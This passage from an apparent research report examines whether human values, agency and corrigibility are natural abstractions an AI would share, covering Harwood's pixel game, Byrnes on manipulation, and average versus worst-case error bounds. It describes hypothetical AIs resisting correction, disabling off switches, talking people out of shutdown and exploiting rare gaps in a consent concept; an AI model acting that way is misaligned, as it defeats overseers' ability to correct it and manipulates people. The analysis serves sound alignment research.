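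The sample of minds is also narrow. These studies compare artificial neural networks, mostly of a few related designs, that learned from photographs people chose to take and sentences people chose to write. A caption that mentions a dog but not the pattern of the carpet reflects a human judgment about what is worth noticing. Convergence on "dog" might then reflect either the world or the choices of the people who recorded it. Huh and colleagues also cite studies in which networks resemble the visual systems of brains, which at least have a different origin, but those networks had also learned mostly from pictures taken by people. Studies of systems trained on raw measurements that nobody had selected or labelled would be more informative.

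### Whether abstractions depend on the observer

Alfred Harwood, one of the two researchers who found the mistake in Wentworth and Lorell's proof, thinks that minds converge almost entirely because they are similar, not because the world has natural concepts. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, he imagines a game on a grid of 36 pixels, where a player moves a cursor to switch pixels between black and white. One player scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. If its program has to be short, it will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". With unlimited memory, it could store a separate rule for every pixel and need neither concept. A second player, identical except that it scores for a white rim around a black square, would develop "rim" and "middle" instead.

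Senses make a difference too, since a mind that saw through a black-and-white camera would not form the concept "blue". Honeybees use a dance to tell each other where to find nectar, and people needed years of study to understand it. Harwood worries that a defender of the hypothesis can explain away every such case by requiring similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, until the hypothesis is close to the claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

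Wentworth accepted only one of these requirements in full, that the minds must deal with mostly the same environment. He replied that different senses make convergence harder, but that capability can make up for them. People cannot see radio waves or infrared light, yet both became useful concepts as science advanced. He did not require similar goals or constraints, and called a lack of convergence across different goals and constraints "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. He required instead that fairly general abilities help achieve the goals, and that the systems actually acquire those abilities. A mind could always do without natural abstractions by simulating every particle, but this would take an absurd amount of computation. Weaker minds would use only some of the natural abstractions, though still from the same discrete set.

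The pixel game does not meet Wentworth's condition, because a player can get a perfect score without any general ability. Another reader pointed out that if both players shared a board, each would have to predict the other, so the first would have a reason to learn "rim". This is a good reply to the claim that minds with different goals must have different concepts. But "rim" would be useful only because another player happens to care about it, so it is natural in a weaker sense than a gear's speed is.

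Wentworth's answer makes the hypothesis testable, provided that researchers decide in advance what counts as a capable system. Otherwise they could dismiss any system with strange concepts as not general enough. The clearest evidence against him would be two systems that both performed well across a wide range of tasks in the same environment, but whose concepts could not be translated into each other with reasonable effort. Capable systems that used a continuous range of mixtures instead of distinct concepts would also count against him. The studies of alignment come closest to looking for the first kind of evidence, but they measure overall similarity, not how hard it is to translate particular concepts.

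A more philosophical objection is that thermodynamics relies partly on the observer's choices, even in Wentworth's example of a gas in a box, which he thinks any mind would summarize by its energy, volume and number of particles. The entropy of a gas depends on how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer has measured. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so to count arrangements a physicist has to divide the possibilities into cells, and nothing in the gas determines how large the cells should be. If the physicist tracks the exact probabilities instead of averaging them over cells, the entropy of an isolated gas never increases.

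This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because for a fixed number of particles, changing the size of the cells adds the same constant to every entropy and leaves comparisons between states unchanged. Energy, volume and particle number can be defined without cells. The objection does show that a summary is good only relative to what an observer can measure and needs to predict. Water pressure is an excellent summary for a plumber, but it leaves out the individual molecular collisions that can knock a bacterium off course. Most current AI systems learn from data recorded at a human scale, with instruments people designed, which is a good reason to expect them to share many human concepts. That reason would weaken if developers trained them mainly on other kinds of data.

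## Whether values, agency and corrigibility are natural, and whether shared concepts survive optimization

The evidence that networks share broad categories comes mostly from concepts like "car" and "dog", but alignment needs concepts like values, agency and corrigibility. Premise 3 is that these are natural too, and premise 5 is that their definitions keep working when a powerful system optimizes against them.

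### Values and the things people value

Wentworth later explained that his 70% estimate from 2020 was about the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about. At the time of that explanation, he thought these were at least 85% likely to be natural abstractions. He was less sure that values themselves are.

Liberty is an example of an input to people's values. Sharing the concept lets two people argue about how much liberty to give up for safety, but it doesn't settle the argument. Wentworth doubts that values are natural mainly because they differ so much between distant cultures. If people weigh liberty against safety differently, there is no single weighting for an AI to converge on.

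An AI that predicts people would still have a reason to represent their values. One reader of Wentworth's work argued that treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to predict what they will do. Knowing what they will come to value also helps, as when an adult guesses what a young cousin will care about in ten years. Representing those values would not make the AI share them, but researchers could look for the representation inside the AI and try to use it as a target.

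Developers might find several natural concepts of human values. In *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them*, the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner points out that people have many vocabularies for describing one another, and that more than one of these contains something called "human values". For example, a smoker might buy a pack a day and say she wants to quit. What she buys, what she says she wants and what she would want after thinking it over all help to predict something about her. If one of these is a natural concept of her values, the others probably are too, and Steiner adds that there may be a continuous range of them. The structure of the world would then rule out some concepts but leave several, and developers would need very careful examples to pick out the one they meant.

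*Reply To*, a response to Steiner, argues that some abstractions are more natural than others, because more learning systems favor them or can represent them simply. It also argues that AIs will use the most natural ones. But its author guesses that the most natural concept of values is not quite the values people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue. A commenter pointed out that this seems to concede the problem, since the AI would learn something other than what people want it to optimize.

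A better reply, from a commenter on Steiner's post, is that the first powerful AIs may not need a concept of human values. An AI could solve a narrow technical problem without optimizing the rest of the world very hard, leave no strange side effects, and shut down when it finished. It would still need a definition of "side effect" that separates the changes people would mind from the countless others they wouldn't, but that definition wouldn't have to withstand as much optimization.

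### What corrigibility requires

Nate Soares and colleagues gave the usual definition of corrigibility in 2015. A corrigible agent must let its developers change it or switch it off, and must not deceive them. It must also repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, and preserve them in any systems it builds.

Later researchers have changed the list. The philosopher Elliott Thornley works on a narrower problem, in which an agent must shut down when someone presses a button and must not try to prevent or cause the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing it, because it might be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps the ban and builds a corrigible agent from five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring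 to people, keeping the off switch within their reach, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task.

A definition that needs five parts seems more like a list of things people want than a natural concept. This is only weak evidence that the concept is unnatural, because people often list the symptoms of something before they understand it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, has suggested that corrigibility might have a simple core that aliens would also discover if they tried to build a corrigible AI.

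Corrigibility could be a natural concept without being a natural way for an AI to behave. An AI may understand corrigibility perfectly and still resist correction, because changing its goals would usually interfere with achieving its current ones. *Simplifying Corrigibility* argues that corrigible behavior is partly natural. In its view, an AI that wanted roughly what people want and did not mind being modified would try to give itself almost all the other properties on the list, but its willingness to be modified would not arise by itself.

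Developers may be able to make an AI willing to accept changes. *Corrigibility Transformation* calls a goal corrigible if it allows changes that people request through designated channels, and presents a method for making nearly any goal corrigible without losing performance. The method relies on predictions of the reward an agent would get if it could block changes without penalty. The definition is precise, but it does not specify how the AI may influence what people request.

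### Yudkowsky's two doubts

Yudkowsky expects AIs to share some human concepts much more than others. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less agreement on concepts about possible actions, and least on what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them.

Yudkowsky considers both corrigibility and human values to be heavily reflective. His example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand", which depends on the reader's mind even though it sounds like a property of a textbook. An AI that experiences nothing like effort might instead classify problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them.

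Wentworth replied about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI would not use "easy to understand" the way people do, but he thought "easy for a human to understand" might well be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict humans. This answer is good but limited. Human minds are part of an AI's environment, so a concept that depends on how they work can still describe facts outside the AI. Researchers could use such a concept as long as they did not assume that the AI cared about it.

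Wentworth also suggested that corrigibility may not be reflective at all. He and Lorell had compared two cooks baking a cake. One cares only about the cake and has no objection to melting the oven once the cake is done. The other is a restaurant chef who bakes the cake to help the restaurant succeed, and so keeps the oven working, cleans the counter, and puts the eggs back where the other chefs can find them. Wentworth and Lorell think that a goal pursued only as a means comes with built-in limits: don't make other people's tasks harder, behave predictably, and let others see what you are doing. These limits sound a lot like corrigibility, and none of them refers to the inner workings of the chef's mind.

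The chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, but Wentworth and Lorell admit that a chef might happily inconvenience a taxi driver in another city. They hope to extend the idea to strangers by having an AI protect the things that almost every goal requires, such as money and working equipment. That would protect people's ability to pursue their goals, but it would not obviously stop the AI from changing those goals.

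Yudkowsky also doubts that current training methods can reliably point an AI at a target its builders choose, even if the AI already has the right concept. He guesses that most of his disagreement with others is about this. Wentworth shares the doubt and hopes for other methods, such as finding the process inside a trained system that searches for plans and giving it a new target. The doubt does not count against premise 3, but it limits how useful the premise is, because finding the concept of corrigibility in an AI would not make the AI corrigible.

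### Manipulable goals

An AI could avoid being switched off by disabling its off switch or by talking people out of using it, and a definition of corrigibility has to rule out both. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that the second is harder to rule out, because human goals are under-determined and easy to influence. A doctor explaining a risk and a con man can both change what a person wants, and Byrnes knows of no principled way to separate good counsel from manipulation.

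He thinks people draw the line using a mistaken intuition about free will. They consider an action their own if it originates in their own will, and manipulated if it originates in someone else's. But every desire has earlier causes in biology and circumstance. The better a mind can model a person, the less this intuition matches what it knows, so a very capable AI would have little use for it. "Manipulation" and "corrigibility" would then be simple concepts only within a false picture of how people work.

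Byrnes looked for a better definition and found problems with every candidate. One compares what a person wants with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but telling people true facts also changes what they want, so the AI would have to avoid that too. Another requires the AI not to care what people end up wanting. But an AI can hardly explain a new and difficult idea without trying to make people understand it, and changing their beliefs often changes their desires. A third depends on whether the AI is moving people toward the conclusions they would reach after unlimited reflection. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he doesn't know how to train an AI to have such an abstract aim, and he isn't sure that reflection leads to a definite result. He currently guesses that corrigibility, empowerment and agency have no true names, or none that would be useful for alignment.

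Several readers thought Byrnes was giving up too much. One described deception without mentioning free will: A tells B falsehoods or partial truths, B predictably forms false beliefs, and B acts on them in a way that serves A. Byrnes agrees that a muddled everyday concept can have a precise counterpart that captures many of its connotations. That may be enough for ordinary use, but a powerful optimizer would have reason to look for what the precise version leaves out, such as ways to change people's desires without giving them a single false belief.

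Another commenter gave a reason to expect a true name. General intelligence seems to work by splitting problems into subproblems and passing each one to a copy of the same problem-solver. A solver could often do its own job better by taking over a solver with a different job, but if this happened all the time, the system could never finish anything complicated. So a working general intelligence must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other, and different minds might converge on the same one. The commenter was frustrated that the argument doesn't show what this mechanism might be.

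Byrnes replied that human minds do not consist of separate solvers. If you have ten minutes to dry a wool sweater before going out, you don't shrink it in a hot dryer, because your wish to look nice stays in the back of your mind while you think about drying. He thinks the only lesson for AI is the obvious one that it should keep its supervisor's preferences in mind in the same way. The commenter objected that people often get caught up in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, but said they notice the failure afterwards and learn from it.

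Even if the commenter is right about how intelligence works, the comparison with people and AIs is imperfect. The parts of a mind serve a common goal, so one part has interfered with another if it makes the mind worse at achieving that goal. When an AI persuades a person, the standard for interference would have to be the person's goals, which the AI may be changing.

### Agency and the measure-theory comparison

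Chan, Lang and Jenner agree that alignment would be easier if AIs shared human concepts, but they doubt that a theory built for physical things like trees would help much with a mathematical concept like agency. The patches of a gear rotate at the same speed because they belong to one piece of metal. A bacterium swimming toward sugar and a chess program may both be agents, but examining one reveals almost nothing about the other. A theory based on information shared between parts of the world is therefore of little use here. They advise people who hope to define agency this way to spend much more effort on mathematical abstraction.

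They also question Wentworth's view that a definition of values has to wait for an account of abstraction. People calculated odds for gambling and insurance for more than two centuries before Andrey Kolmogorov used measure theory to give probability its modern foundation in 1933, yet a similar argument would imply that nobody can do probability without measure theory. The critics do not think the comparison refutes Wentworth, but it makes them cautious.

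Wentworth replied that he was more optimistic about success, and that people would see the need for a theory of abstraction only after trying repeatedly to define agency without one. Outsiders can't easily check the second claim. He could also have said that early probability theory only had to be useful, while a true name has to survive strong optimization. The comparison with probability theory is a good reason to study agency without waiting for a complete theory of abstraction, but a weaker reason to expect robust results.

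### Whether every shared concept has a true name

A commenter on Wentworth's essay about true names asked what the true name of a crab or a ghost would be. A true name might also miss what people care about. The theory of "tiling agents", for example, gives an exact account of agents that build successors, but only of agents that can prove things about those successors, and the commenter did not think such proofs were what mattered. Or the exact theory might be too far removed from the problem. The Standard Model of particle physics covers all the physics behind protein folding, but predicting how proteins fold still took AlphaFold, a neural network.

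Wentworth replies to such doubts that concepts usually look messy until someone finds the right formulation. As an undergraduate in systems biology, he argued with his adviser that some of their research goals were unrealistic because biology was inherently messy, but he later decided he had been completely wrong. Better evidence that a concept really is messy would be that many capable people with strong incentives had tried to define it cleanly and failed. He thinks there is little such evidence, because few people have the necessary skill.

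He is right that apparent messiness proves little, but past successes are also weak evidence, since people remember the concepts that turned out well. Heat got an exact definition, but phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things, never did because it did not exist. If Byrnes is right about free will, manipulation may also have no exact definition because the concept doesn't refer to anything real.

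Steiner raised a different worry, that Wentworth's nail market example works only while the factory owner is not too clever and the economy is not too irrational. Wentworth answered that the mathematics of efficient markets describes when it fails. That is an advantage over a rule of thumb, but a definition with known limits protects people only if the AI cannot push the world beyond them.

### Average error and worst-case error

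The 2ε limit behind Wentworth's view of Goodhart's law takes only two lines to derive. Let u(x) be the true value of an outcome x, and let p(x) be its score on a proxy that is never off by more than ε. Let a be the outcome with the highest score and b the outcome that is truly best. Then

u(a) ≥ p(a) − ε ≥ p(b) − ε

p(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε

The first line uses the fact that a scores at least as high as b. The derivation does not depend on how powerful the optimizer is. Premise 4 is therefore stronger than safety requires, since an approximate definition would be enough. But that definition would have to be approximately right in every outcome the optimizer could bring about, including those nobody has imagined.

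The error bounds for natural latents are stated in terms of entropy and mutual information, which are averages over a probability distribution, so an error in a very rare case adds almost nothing to them. When its conditions hold only approximately, the translatability theorem can guarantee that Bob's concept nearly determines Alice's on average, but it doesn't limit how much the two can differ in a particular case.

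An example, which is this report's own, shows why this matters. Suppose a person and an AI each have a yes-or-no concept of consent, and their answers differ with probability 0.001. Once the AI's answer is known, the remaining uncertainty about the person's answer is at most

−0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.011 bits

If an AI and a person disagree about whether someone has consented in only 0.1% of situations, their concepts are an excellent match by the theory's standards. But suppose the AI's task is to obtain consent, and it finds that the easiest way is to create one of the rare situations in which it would answer yes and the person would answer no. If it can do this every time, the rate of disagreement rises to 100%.

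The example shows that a small average error does not guarantee safety under strong optimization. Natural latents might still work in practice, because an AI might be unable to create the rare situations or have nothing to gain from them. If the error were exactly zero, the two concepts could differ only in situations that had zero probability under the original distribution, so the AI could exploit only those.

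Limits on the AI's influence would help too. If its actions could not make any situation more than ten times as likely as before, the rate of disagreement would be at most 1%. An average bound may therefore be good enough for the narrow, weakly optimizing AI that Steiner's reader had in mind. But Premise 5 is about strong optimization, which needs a bound that holds in every situation the AI could create. The approximate version of the translatability theorem does not provide such a bound.
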